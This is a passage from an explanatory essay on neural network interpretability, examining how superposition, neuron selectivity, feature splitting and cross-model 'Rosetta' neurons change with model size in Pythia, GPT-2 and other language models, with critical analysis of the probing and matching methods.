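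Compound words are well suited to superposition because only one can end at a given token, so the layer never has to represent two at once. It only has to produce a larger sum for the right compound than for any wrong one. A feature such as "this text is French" can be active together with many others, and the model has to detect it from many small clues, so sharing neurons is riskier.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Their argument starts from *n* features, only one of which can be active at a time, spaced evenly around a circle of radius α in two dimensions. Suppose that a decoder reads them as in the toy model, with a bias *b*. The active feature has to give a reading of 1 and its nearest neighbours a reading of 0, which requires

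$$\alpha^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)=1, \qquad b=-\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

For 5 features, α² is about 1.4 and *b* is about −0.4. For 20 features, they are about 20 and −19. As more features crowd into the plane, the decoder needs longer weight vectors to tell neighbours apart and a more negative bias to cancel the overlap. The product of bias and weight length therefore falls as *n* grows. (The formula that Gurnee and colleagues print for this product is actually the one for *b* alone, but both quantities fall, so the argument still holds.)

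Gurnee and colleagues calculated this product for every neuron in all seven models. The early layers stood out for the large weights and negative biases expected from the argument, and they concluded that the first quarter of the layers probably uses much more superposition than the rest. They acknowledge that this evidence is suggestive. The construction has one neuron for each feature, so it describes superposition in the residual stream, and something else could cause the same pattern in the weights.

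The pattern separates early from late layers more clearly than small from large models. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* that, by this measure, Pythia 410M looks more monosemantic than Pythia 6.9B, but Pythia 1B looks less monosemantic than Pythia 1.4B. They also found no consistent trend among GPT-2 models and the related GPT-Neo 2.7B. They caution that models trained differently may not be comparable, though this is less of a concern within Pythia.

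### What happens when a French neuron is removed

To test whether a model uses its language neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed a single French neuron's activation at zero and measured the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. The loss on French text rose by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other kinds of text barely changed.

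This is a 40-fold fall, close to the 43-fold rise in the total number of neurons. Two measurements can't establish that a neuron's importance is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Because of rounding alone, the true fall could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 57-fold. The two models also differ in width, depth and how well they predict French in the first place.

A later experiment with three model sizes doesn't match this proportion. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of ablating neurons associated with the "agent" of a sentence, the person or thing that acts. The effect was −8.3% in Pythia 70M, −1.5% in Pythia 160M and indistinguishable from zero in Pythia 410M. Ablating random neurons made little difference in any of the models. From 70M to 160M, the effect fell more than fivefold while the number of neurons only tripled.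 The task and the feature differ from those in the French experiment, but both experiments found smaller effects in larger models.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, repeated the French ablation on the 70M, 1B and 6.9B models and also found a smaller effect in the larger models. They took this as a hint that monosemanticity declines with scale, but that doesn't follow, because a neuron can respond only to French and still matter little if other neurons carry the same information. In their own results, the loss rose sharply only on French text, which suggests that the neurons remained selective.

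*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) showed that a neuron can be selective for a feature yet matter little to the model's loss. In Pythia 70M, 229 neurons distinguished German from English with an F1 above 0.85 at some point during training, but ablating most of them did not noticeably affect the loss. The most important one reached an F1 of 0.9 early in training, when the model barely relied on it. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by 0.4% at the 20th checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and by more than 10% at the 100th. Ablation therefore measures how much a model relies on a neuron, not whether the neuron is dedicated to one feature.

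### More neurons to choose from

A more basic problem with the probing results is that a larger model has more neurons to choose from. The best of 524,288 neurons will tend to match a given feature better than the best of 12,288, even if the typical neuron is no different.

If each neuron's score for a feature were an independent draw from the same normal distribution, the best neuron in the 70M model would score about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and the best in the 6.9B model about 4.7. Real neurons' scores are not independent, but the example shows that the best score can rise just because a model has more neurons.

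Testing on held-out text exposes neurons that matched the training examples by luck, but this solves only part of the problem. A larger collection of neurons will also contain better matches that are not due to luck, and these will do well on new text too. Gurnee and colleagues also used the held-out scores to choose the best layer, from 6 layers in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. This gives the larger models more chances of a lucky result, though the effect is probably small with thousands of examples.

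I expect that having more neurons would by itself raise the scores in every collection that had room to improve. The number of neurons therefore doesn't easily explain why representations of programming languages became sparser with size and those of parts of speech didn't.

In one of several controls, Gurnee and colleagues found that a single neuron chosen by the difference in its average activation had an average F1 of 0.83 across features and models, compared with 0.57 for a random neuron. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.89 and 0.76, so the advantage over random neurons roughly halved. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which uses neurons to detect false factual answers, reports a similar decline in this advantage as the number of neurons grows, because large random sets recover much of the same information. Results for small *k* are therefore the most informative about individual neurons.

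For the comparison across sizes, they also used a baseline that projects a layer's activations onto *k* random directions and trains a classifier on the result. This shows how much a probe can learn without choosing its neurons. But the baseline doesn't correct for the number of neurons available, because it never picks the best of thousands of random directions.

They made that correction in another experiment, on compound words in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B. They multiplied a layer's activations by a random matrix, which produces as many mixed directions as there are neurons, and searched these for the best ones in the same way. With five random matrices, they found that individual neurons did better than the random directions, so the neuron axes are meaningful in that model. Running the same comparison at all seven sizes would show whether the neurons' advantage grows with model size.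 Another option would be to sample the same number of neurons from each model.

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, did something like the latter. They drew 1,000 random neurons from each of six Pythia models, again from 70M to 6.9B, and tested them on three of Gurnee and colleagues' collections. Their score for an activation *z* is its squared distance from the neuron's mean, divided by the neuron's variance:

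$$\phi(z)=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

They averaged this score over each feature's examples and took the feature with the highest average. With nine equally common languages, a neuron that is fully on for one language and off for the rest would score 8, and a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on language would score about 1. As the models grew, the average score of the random neurons fell, while that of the best neurons rose.

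Both results can be true. A larger model can have more neurons dedicated to these languages even if they make up a smaller share of its neurons, as in the earlier invented example with two layers. But the falling score doesn't show that the typical neuron has become more polysemantic. A neuron dedicated to chess or chemistry would also score close to 1 on a test of nine languages. If larger models use more of their neurons for specialised subjects, the average score on these collections will fall even if every neuron is dedicated to something.

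The difference between the best neurons and typical ones also matters for newer work. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) predicts that neurons recurring across independently trained models become more selective with scale, relative to other neurons. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used k-sparse probes to compare ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the MLP blocks. They took the best result over all layers and experts, so the number of candidates could also affect their comparison.

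### Composition and superposition

If no single neuron detects a feature well but five neurons together do, the feature might be in superposition. It might also be made up of several simpler features that each have their own neuron, which is called composition. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that people often conflate the two when they say that a representation is spread over many neurons.

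Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for athletes. A model might have one neuron for all athletes, several polysemantic neurons that together identify athletes, or a separate neuron for each sport. Suppose there are five equally common sports, each with its own perfect neuron. Each neuron has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.2 for athletes as a whole, so its F1 is 0.33. All five together have an F1 of 1. A researcher who looked only at these scores could mistake five dedicated neurons for superposition.

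In this case, we can tell the difference by checking which neurons fire together. If each sport has its own neuron, only one of them should fire for a given athlete, whereas polysemantic neurons that identify athletes jointly should fire together. But this test doesn't work for a feature such as "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer". All three would fire for such a player, even without superposition.

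If a small model has one neuron for athletes and a larger one has five neurons for five sports, F1 at *k* = 1 for "athlete" is lower in the larger model even though it has more dedicated neurons. The plain-text features that look less sparse in larger models could be cases of this. The larger model may not use the feature that the researcher chose.

Precision and recall can help identify such mismatches. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with high recall but low precision for passive verbs. It fired on all of them, but also on adjacent prepositions and some past participles. Another neuron had high precision but low recall for verbs, because it fired on most verbs but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matched a standard grammatical category well, though each might match a category the model uses. However, high recall with low precision can also be a sign of superposition,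 and all of the compound-word neurons had this pattern.

### Second meanings that the tests miss

A high F1 can also make a neuron look more specialized than it is. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

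For example, suppose a neuron fires on every title token and on 0.1% of all other tokens. If title tokens make up 26% of a test set, the neuron's precision is above 99%. But if they make up only 0.1% of ordinary text, about half of its activations there are on other tokens.

More data can also reveal other sequences that activate a neuron. One neuron in Pythia 70M responds to "prime factors" and many other sequences. Gurnee and colleagues first examined its activations on 300 million tokens. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on part of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Averaging activations over a whole passage, as they did when probing for languages, makes brief activations on unrelated words even harder to notice. They therefore checked their example neurons token by token, though this can still miss a very rare meaning.

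If larger models represent more rare features, they may also have more neurons with rare second meanings. A fixed set of test examples would then overstate the number of dedicated neurons more in larger models than in smaller ones. Nobody has measured this bias in the Pythia comparison.

### One family of models

The experiments used an early version of Pythia, which EleutherAI has since updated. Because all seven models come from this one family, the trends could be specific to it. Gurnee and colleagues thought this unlikely. They expected their basic findings to apply to the leading models of 2023, though their largest model was less than a tenth the size of those. They were less confident about features that are not binary, such as a person's height.

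Researchers have since applied sparse probing to other model families. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses 113 yes-or-no tasks to compare neurons with learned features in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Herbst and colleagues tested 58 concepts in 12 models to compare architectures. These comparisons don't show whether the averages for the seven Pythia models hold for other families as model size increases.

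## How individual features change with size

The averages for each collection of features combine several trends. Gurnee and colleagues also tracked individual features across the seven Pythia models, using the F1 score of the neuron that best matched each feature. Some features, including facts about people and some properties of a whole passage, had a closely matching neuron only in models above a certain size. Others had a worse match in larger models. Many either stayed the same or varied seemingly at random.

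Gurnee and colleagues suggested that scores rise when larger models learn rarer features and fall when larger models replace a broad feature with several narrower ones. Both explanations are interpretations of the scores, because the researchers did not trace what became of a small model's neurons in the larger models.

### Larger models learn rarer features

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers the first explanation. It supposes that a language model learns separate units, called quanta, such as a fact or the ability to add two numbers. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and a well-trained network first learns the quanta that reduce the loss most. A larger network therefore has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus some less useful ones.

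Suppose that a fraction *p<sub>k</sub>* of predictions rely on the *k*th quantum, with *p<sub>k</sub>* proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that rely on it, the loss that remains after learning the first *n* depends on how common the others are:

$$L_n - L_\infty \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

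If each quantum takes up *C* parameters, a network with *N* parameters can learn roughly *N*/*C* quanta. This part of the loss then falls in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, the kind of smooth power law that researchers observe as models grow.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network must determine whether three particular bits, out of 100, contain an odd number of ones. The input also indicates which subtask to solve. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, so some were much more common than others. Among networks with 10 to 500 neurons, wider ones learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. Each subtask had an approximate network size below which it wasn't learned, but these sizes differed, so the average loss fell smoothly as size increased.

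For the first six Pythia models, the loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit the curve. If this exponent reflects the frequency of quanta, a tenfold increase in parameters lets a model learn quanta about 12 times rarer.

The assumption that each quantum needs a fixed number of parameters also implies that the number of quanta per neuron would rise about 8-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model. Across that range, the number of parameters outside the embeddings (the tables that convert between tokens and vectors) grows about 340-fold, while the number of neurons grows 43-fold. This isn't an estimate of features per neuron, because one quantum may involve attention layers and several features.

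The evidence that language models learn in discrete units, or quanta, is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared how well models of different sizes predicted individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss fell suddenly at one size, but more typically it fell across several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens relies on many quanta. If so, both sudden and gradual improvements fit the hypothesis, so these curves are a weak test of it. The study also had only one training run per size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

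Michaud and colleagues also tried to find quanta directly, by grouping 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's correct predictions according to which parameters affected them. Many groups had an understandable theme, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. They put the uncertainty in the measured exponent at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with quite different exponents. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends their model and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel.

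Even if models learn features in order of usefulness, a model may need to be much wider to give a feature its own neuron than to learn it at all. In the earlier capacity calculation with importance proportional to 1/*i*, a network starts to represent the 1,000th feature at a width of about 50, but gives it a full dimension only at about 4,500. Pythia's width grows only 8-fold from the smallest model to the largest. A jump in the best neuron's score could therefore come from a feature that the smaller models already represented across several shared neurons. A probe that reads the whole layer could show whether the smaller models represented it.

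### Why small models miss rare tasks

Michaud and colleagues treat model size as a limit on how many quanta fit into a network. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue that training also matters, because small models can fail to learn rare tasks that they could learn if trained on those tasks alone.

Their theory concerns small networks trained on a mixture of regression tasks. To solve a task, a network has to represent certain directions of the input, called the task's features. All tasks share the network's *N* dimensions. Huang and colleagues prove that the best network keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength in that task.

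Huang and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of 32 tasks. The *k*th most common task has a frequency proportional to 1/*k* and its *j*th feature has a strength proportional to 1/*j*², so the feature's utility is proportional to 1/(*kj*²). If networks retain features in order of utility, the rarest task should get its first feature only when a network has about 45 dimensions, by which point the most common task should have five. The trained networks retained features in the predicted order, and training them up to ten times longer did not reduce the loss further.

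Like the toy model without a ReLU, these networks keep some features at right angles and drop the others, because they are linear and their inputs are not sparse. They hold one feature per dimension at every width. The theory therefore predicts which features a wider network adds, but not whether a network packs features more densely as it widens.

Huang and colleagues also explain how training produces this result. When a narrow network trains on an example of a rare task, its weights change to fit that task, but updates from common tasks overwrite the change before the next rare example arrives. A wider network has enough room to fit the common tasks well, so their updates become small and the rare task's features can build up. Huang and colleagues call the overwriting "gradient interference". It happens between weight updates, whereas the interference discussed so far is an error in reading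 features that are active together.

Researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples at once, so the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch of examples and lost it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to improve with each batch.

They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, using the training code of OLMo, an open family of models. Most of the growth was in width, as the smallest model had 8 layers and the others had 16. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into ordinary text, both using 100 arbitrary tokens. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them as if they were numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The frequency of the examples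 ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller models needed, and they also did well on pairs of tokens that were not in the training data. Huang and colleagues also supplied the same number of comparison examples in bursts up to 100 batches apart, and the longest gaps led to a higher loss on the task.

In three of the models, they also measured the cosine similarity between the weight update from ordinary text and the update that would most improve performance on the comparison task, using the neurons most affected by that task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09, which they attribute to chance overlap. In the one-billion-parameter model, it was almost exactly zero (± 0.02). Unrelated vectors tend to be closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, so width alone should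 explain some of this difference. When a batch contained examples of the task, the whole batch's update had a similarity to the task direction of 0.08 ± 0.02 in the one-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in a 300-million-parameter model.

Huang and colleagues measured three models on one artificial task, and they present the results as supporting evidence for one of several explanations of scaling. The results are still relevant to the Pythia models, which share their training data, so a given fact about a person was equally common for all of them. A small model may lack a neuron for that fact because more common features crowded it out, even if it could have learned the fact from different data. But Huang and colleagues measured whether models represented the features of a task, not whether those features had their own neurons.

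### How splitting lowers a neuron's score

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate splitting with tokens in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all of them, while a larger model might have separate neurons for different uses of capitals, such as abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet.

We can see how this affects the F1 score by inventing a test set with 1,000 capitalised tokens and 3,000 others:

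| Neuron | Capitalised tokens it fires on | Other tokens it fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 for "all capitals" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: all capitals | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger model: abbreviations | 500 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Larger model: code constants | 300 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| Larger model: shouting | 200 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The best single neuron in the larger model is the one for abbreviations, so F1 at *k* = 1 falls from 1 to 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. It falls even though three dedicated neurons have replaced one, and each is more specific than the original. A probe reaches 0.89 with two neurons and 1 with all three.

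If we probe for abbreviations instead, the same change looks like an improvement. The small model's neuron fires on all 500 abbreviations but also on 500 other capitalised tokens, so its F1 is 0.67. The larger model's abbreviation neuron has an F1 of 1. A neuron can therefore seem to appear or disappear with size depending on how broadly a researcher defines the feature.

This example is hypothetical, as Gurnee and colleagues did not show that one capitals neuron in a small Pythia model corresponds to three in a larger one. Some of the neurons they studied also don't fit such neat categories. Neurons that seemed to detect particular types of athlete mostly fired on any word related to the sport, and the apparent ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

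### Splitting in autoencoders

Researchers also call it "splitting" when a larger sparse autoencoder trained on the same model has several more specific latents in place of one general latent. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders of several sizes on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoder with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a format that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. With 4,096 latents, there were three. One fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode readable text. With 16,384 latents, there were many more.

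Bricken and colleagues found that some latents in a smaller autoencoder both split and merged to form the latents of a larger one, so they do not simply branch like a tree. But larger autoencoders generally had more specific latents. For example, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing was replaced by several for "the" in narrower subjects such as machine learning.

The language model's weights, 512 neurons and feature density stayed the same throughout this experiment, so the additional latents show only that a larger autoencoder describes the model's activations in finer detail. But when we compare a small language model with a larger one, both the features and the neurons available to represent them can change.

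Bricken and colleagues conjecture that models represent groups of similar features in directions very close together, and that a small autoencoder combines each group into one latent. If so, the small model in the capitals example may already distinguish abbreviations from shouting, even though its one capitals neuron fires on both. The larger model might then give separate neurons to distinctions that the small model had already learned. We could test whether the small model distinguishes abbreviations from shouting by training a probe on its whole layer to separate them.

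Their results also suggest that a broad feature and a narrower version of it can coexist. The autoencoder with 512 latents had one latent for text in capitals and another that fired on the words in variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. A larger language model could likewise keep a general representation of capitals, perhaps spread over several neurons, while adding neurons for particular uses of capitals.

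### Telling splitting from denser packing

A larger model could also have a lower F1 at *k* = 1 because it packs its features more densely. Suppose that, in the same test set, three polysemantic neurons each fire on all 1,000 capitalised tokens and on 1,000 unrelated ones. Any two of them share 250 of the unrelated tokens, but no unrelated token activates all three. A probe can then identify capitalised tokens by checking whether all three neurons are active:

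| | Three split neurons | Three polysemantic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| F1 with the best neuron | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 with the best two neurons | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| F1 with all three neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Precision of the best neuron | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall of the best neuron | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neurons that fire on each capitalised token | 1 | 3 |
| Share of the best neuron's activations on unrelated tokens | 0% | 50% |

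The F1 scores are identical at every *k*, although the first set of neurons is fully dedicated and the second is not. As in the athlete example, we need to check whether the neurons fire together and whether unrelated tokens activate them.

If the neurons fire on separate groups of capitalised tokens but also on unrelated text, the feature has both split and come to share neurons with other features. This could be common in larger models, since splitting produces more features for the model to represent. If the neurons fire together on capitalised tokens and on nothing else, they may duplicate one another.

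Gurnee and colleagues suggest a more direct test: predicting a broad neuron's activity from the sum of a few more specific ones. In this example, which applies the test across models, the sum of the three split neurons reproduces the small model's capitals neuron exactly, while the sum of the three polysemantic neurons accounts for only two thirds of that neuron's variance.

These tests require someone to judge which inputs are unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues contrast a neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, which have a shared meaning, with one that responds to dice and poetry, and acknowledge that this distinction is subjective. For the capitals neurons, someone would have to decide whether a company name written in capitals counts as an abbreviation.

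Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. In their example, a model has a single on/off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which can be present at a time. Each feature is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron, but this isn't superposition because the model can't tell the two features apart.

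### Features with no clear trend

Some features, such as those for parts of speech and compound words, may show no trend because even small models have learned them. Under the quantization model, these would come early in the list because they are useful for so many predictions.

Other features may never need a dedicated neuron. Gurnee and colleagues failed to find small sets of neurons that identified particular prefixes and suffixes, although probes that used many neurons did fairly well. They suggest that the token's embedding already contains this information, so the MLP layers don't have to compute it. Their probes for false statements kept improving until they used about 1,024 neurons, when they reached 90% accuracy in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these probes picked up a general response to unexpected text instead of a feature for falsehood.

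Changes that appear random could come from differences between training runs. Each of the seven Pythia models comes from a single run, and a different random initialisation might have produced a dedicated neuron for a feature in one model and not in the next. In the experiment with 500 subtasks, Michaud and colleagues found noisier results when they varied network size than when they varied the amount of data, and they suggested that initialisation may affect which subtasks a network learns. Training several models at each size would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

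The score can also stay flat when the neurons change a lot. Suppose a small model had the three polysemantic neurons from the capitals example and a larger model had the three split ones. The larger model would have replaced shared neurons with dedicated ones, but F1 would be the same in both models for one, two and three neurons.

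## Neurons that recur across independently trained models

Sparse probing finds only the features that a researcher thought to test. Comparing independently trained models is a way to look for dedicated neurons without a list of features. If two models each dedicate a neuron to French text, those neurons will fire on the same inputs. A polysemantic neuron is less likely to have a counterpart, because unrelated features can share a neuron in many combinations and both models would have to learn the same combination. Neurons that recur across models are therefore good candidates for dedicated neurons, and counting them at several model sizes indirectly measures how the number of dedicated neurons changes with size.

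Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, found such neurons in image models with different architectures and tasks, and gave them their name.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other four. Two neurons have a correlation of 1 if their activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if there is no linear relationship between them.

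As in sparse probing, a large pool of candidates improves the best match, so the researchers also looked for the best match among randomly mixed directions in each layer. Their score for neuron *i* is the difference between the two, averaged over the set *M* of other models:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\left(\max_j \rho^{m}_{ij}-\max_j \bar\rho^{m}_{ij}\right)$$

Here ρ is the correlation with neuron *j* of model *m*, and ρ̄ is the correlation with the mixed direction *j*. They counted a neuron as universal if its score was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that this threshold has no principled basis. The counts below for GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M are calculated from the percentages they report.

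| Model | Total neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.3% |

GPT-2 medium has almost three times as many neurons as GPT-2 small but fewer universal neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that universality might decline with size and left the question open. The Pythia result is a reason for caution, because that model has as many neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third as many universal ones, and size can't explain that difference.

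Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. The most common kind fires on one word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, to a comma just before the current token, to the token's position in the text, or to a topic such as medicine. Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect if each responds to a single feature. The inputs to the non-universal neurons were mostly close to normally distributed.

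A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons during training, again in five GPT-2 models. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal at the next checkpoint. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so the models rely on them. The experiments compared stages of training but did not compare model sizes.

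### Matching neurons between model families

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (June 2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues extended the search to much larger language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. The models range from about 100 million to about 30 billion parameters. Each comparison pairs models of similar size from different families, such as Pythia 6.9B with OPT 6.7B, so the two differ in more than their random initialization.

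Different model families may split the same text into different tokens. For example, "playground" might be one token in one model and two, "play" and "ground", in another. The researchers therefore kept only the token boundaries that both models share and averaged each neuron's activations over the tokens between those boundaries. In this example, they would compare one value per neuron for the whole word.

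They ran about 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, through both models and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons, regardless of layer. Two neurons match if each is the other's most highly correlated neuron in the opposite model. If neuron A in the first model correlates best with neuron B in the second, but B correlates better with some other neuron in the first model, A and B don't match. Dravid and colleagues call neurons in matched pairs Rosetta neurons.

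They tested how much text the matching requires by varying the number of tokens from 1,000 to 100 million for one pair of models. The set of matches became more stable with more tokens, and they chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and compute. Matching the largest pair of models took about 24 hours on eight GPUs.

### The count rises and the share falls

In every comparison, the number of Rosetta neurons rose with model size along a power law:

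$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

*N* is the average total number of neurons in the matched models, and the fitted exponents α were between about 0.5 and 0.7. An exponent below 1 means that the number of Rosetta neurons grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The models range from about 40,000 to about 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. The fitted law gives the following changes over that range:

| Exponent α | Growth in the number of Rosetta neurons | Share of all neurons, relative to the smallest models |
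|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1-fold | 14% |
| 0.6 | 10.5-fold | 21% |
| 0.7 | 15.5-fold | 31% |

At an exponent of 0.6, the number of Rosetta neurons rises about tenfold while their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of its original value. Each doubling of the total number of neurons increases the number of Rosetta neurons by only about 50%. The count also rises while the share falls in the invented two-layer example near the beginning. Similarly, when Pythia neurons were tested on languages and other familiar features, the best neurons improved as the average got worse.

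The power laws describe scale rather than width, because *N* counts the neurons in all layers and the experiments don't separate the effects of width and depth.

Dravid and colleagues report that the power laws explain about 99% of the variance, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because each of the five language-model curves has only three to six points. Many possible laws would put three steadily rising points close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Only one comparison, OPT 30B with Qwen2.5 32B, reaches 30 billion parameters. Two of the curves use a stricter definition, counting only neurons that recur in three families instead of two. They show a similar trend, but they reuse models from the other curves, so they don't confirm it independently.

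### What the controls rule out

A larger model has more neurons that could match, so the researchers checked whether the matching procedure could produce the trend by itself. In untrained networks with random weights, they found few matches and no systematic growth with size. In the trained models, they shuffled one model's text positions so that the activations being correlated came from unrelated text. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again with no clear trend. Having more neurons is therefore not enough to produce Rosetta neurons, which depend on both models responding to the same text.

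These controls don't show how closely the matched neurons resemble each other. The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match even if they are only weakly correlated. If the correlations between two models with *N* neurons each were independent random numbers, each of the *N*² pairs would have a 1/(2*N* − 1) chance of being a mutual best match, and about *N*/2 pairs would match without any real resemblance. The controls produced far fewer matches, probably because a few neurons in each model were the best match for many neurons in the other. The number of matches can therefore depend on how evenly the best matches are spread as well as on how many neurons have a true counterpart.

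Dravid and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which accepts two neurons if each is among the other's *k* closest matches. This increased the counts, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1. A stricter rule would be more informative, such as requiring a minimum correlation or subtracting the best match among randomly mixed directions, as in the earlier GPT-2 experiment. Under the stricter definition in that experiment, the number of universal neurons fell from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, whereas the number of Rosetta neurons shared by GPT-2 and Pythia rose over the same two sizes. The experiments also differ in that one compares copies of the same model and the other compares different families. But given their disagreement, it is still unclear whether the number of close matches grows as fast as the number of mutual nearest neighbours.

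### Are Rosetta neurons more selective in larger models?

Dravid and colleagues also report that Rosetta neurons become more selective as models grow, while other neurons do not. They call this the neuron polarization effect.

In language models, they measured selectivity by each neuron's effect on the model's predictions. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream. The model later scores each possible next token by comparing the residual stream with a vector for that token, called its unembedding. For every token *v*, the researchers calculated the cosine *c<sub>v</sub>* between the neuron's output weights and the token's unembedding. They then calculated the excess kurtosis of these cosines over the vocabulary:

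$$\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[(c_v-\bar c)^4\big]}{\operatorname{mean}\big[(c_v-\bar c)^2\big]^2}-3$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and large if a few tokens have cosines far from the rest. It is high for a neuron that promotes or suppresses a small set of tokens, such as years, and has little effect on most others.

In Pythia, the average excess kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while that of the other neurons stayed near zero and declined slightly. OPT and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern.

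However, excess kurtosis also depends on model width. For example, a hypothetical neuron's output weights might have a cosine of 0.2 with 20 of 50,000 tokens, while its cosines with all other tokens behave like those between random directions. Random cosines have a standard deviation of about 1/√*m* in *m* dimensions, so they shrink as the model gets wider. The neuron's excess kurtosis is about 0.3 at a width of 768, as in Pythia 160M, and about 9 at a width of 4,096, as in Pythia 6.9B, even though it promotes the same 20 tokens with the same cosine. For a neuron with no preferred tokens, excess kurtosis is near zero at both widths.

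The wider residual stream could therefore produce some of the polarization on its own. The neuron's effect may be cleaner in the wider model because it affects unrelated tokens less, but that would be a change in the overlap between directions in the residual stream, not in the number of features the neuron responds to.

High excess kurtosis also doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic, because the measure doesn't depend on the neuron's input. A neuron could fire on many unrelated word sequences that all tend to come before a year, and its output would still look selective. Conversely, a neuron that fires only on French text might slightly raise the scores of thousands of French words, so its excess kurtosis could be low. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with selective outputs become common only after about the middle layer of GPT-2 medium, so a group's average also depends on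 which layers its neurons come from. A better test would compare Rosetta neurons with others in the same layer and measure how they respond to text. The GPT-2 experiments already measure this response by recording whether each neuron's input is mostly low with rare high values.

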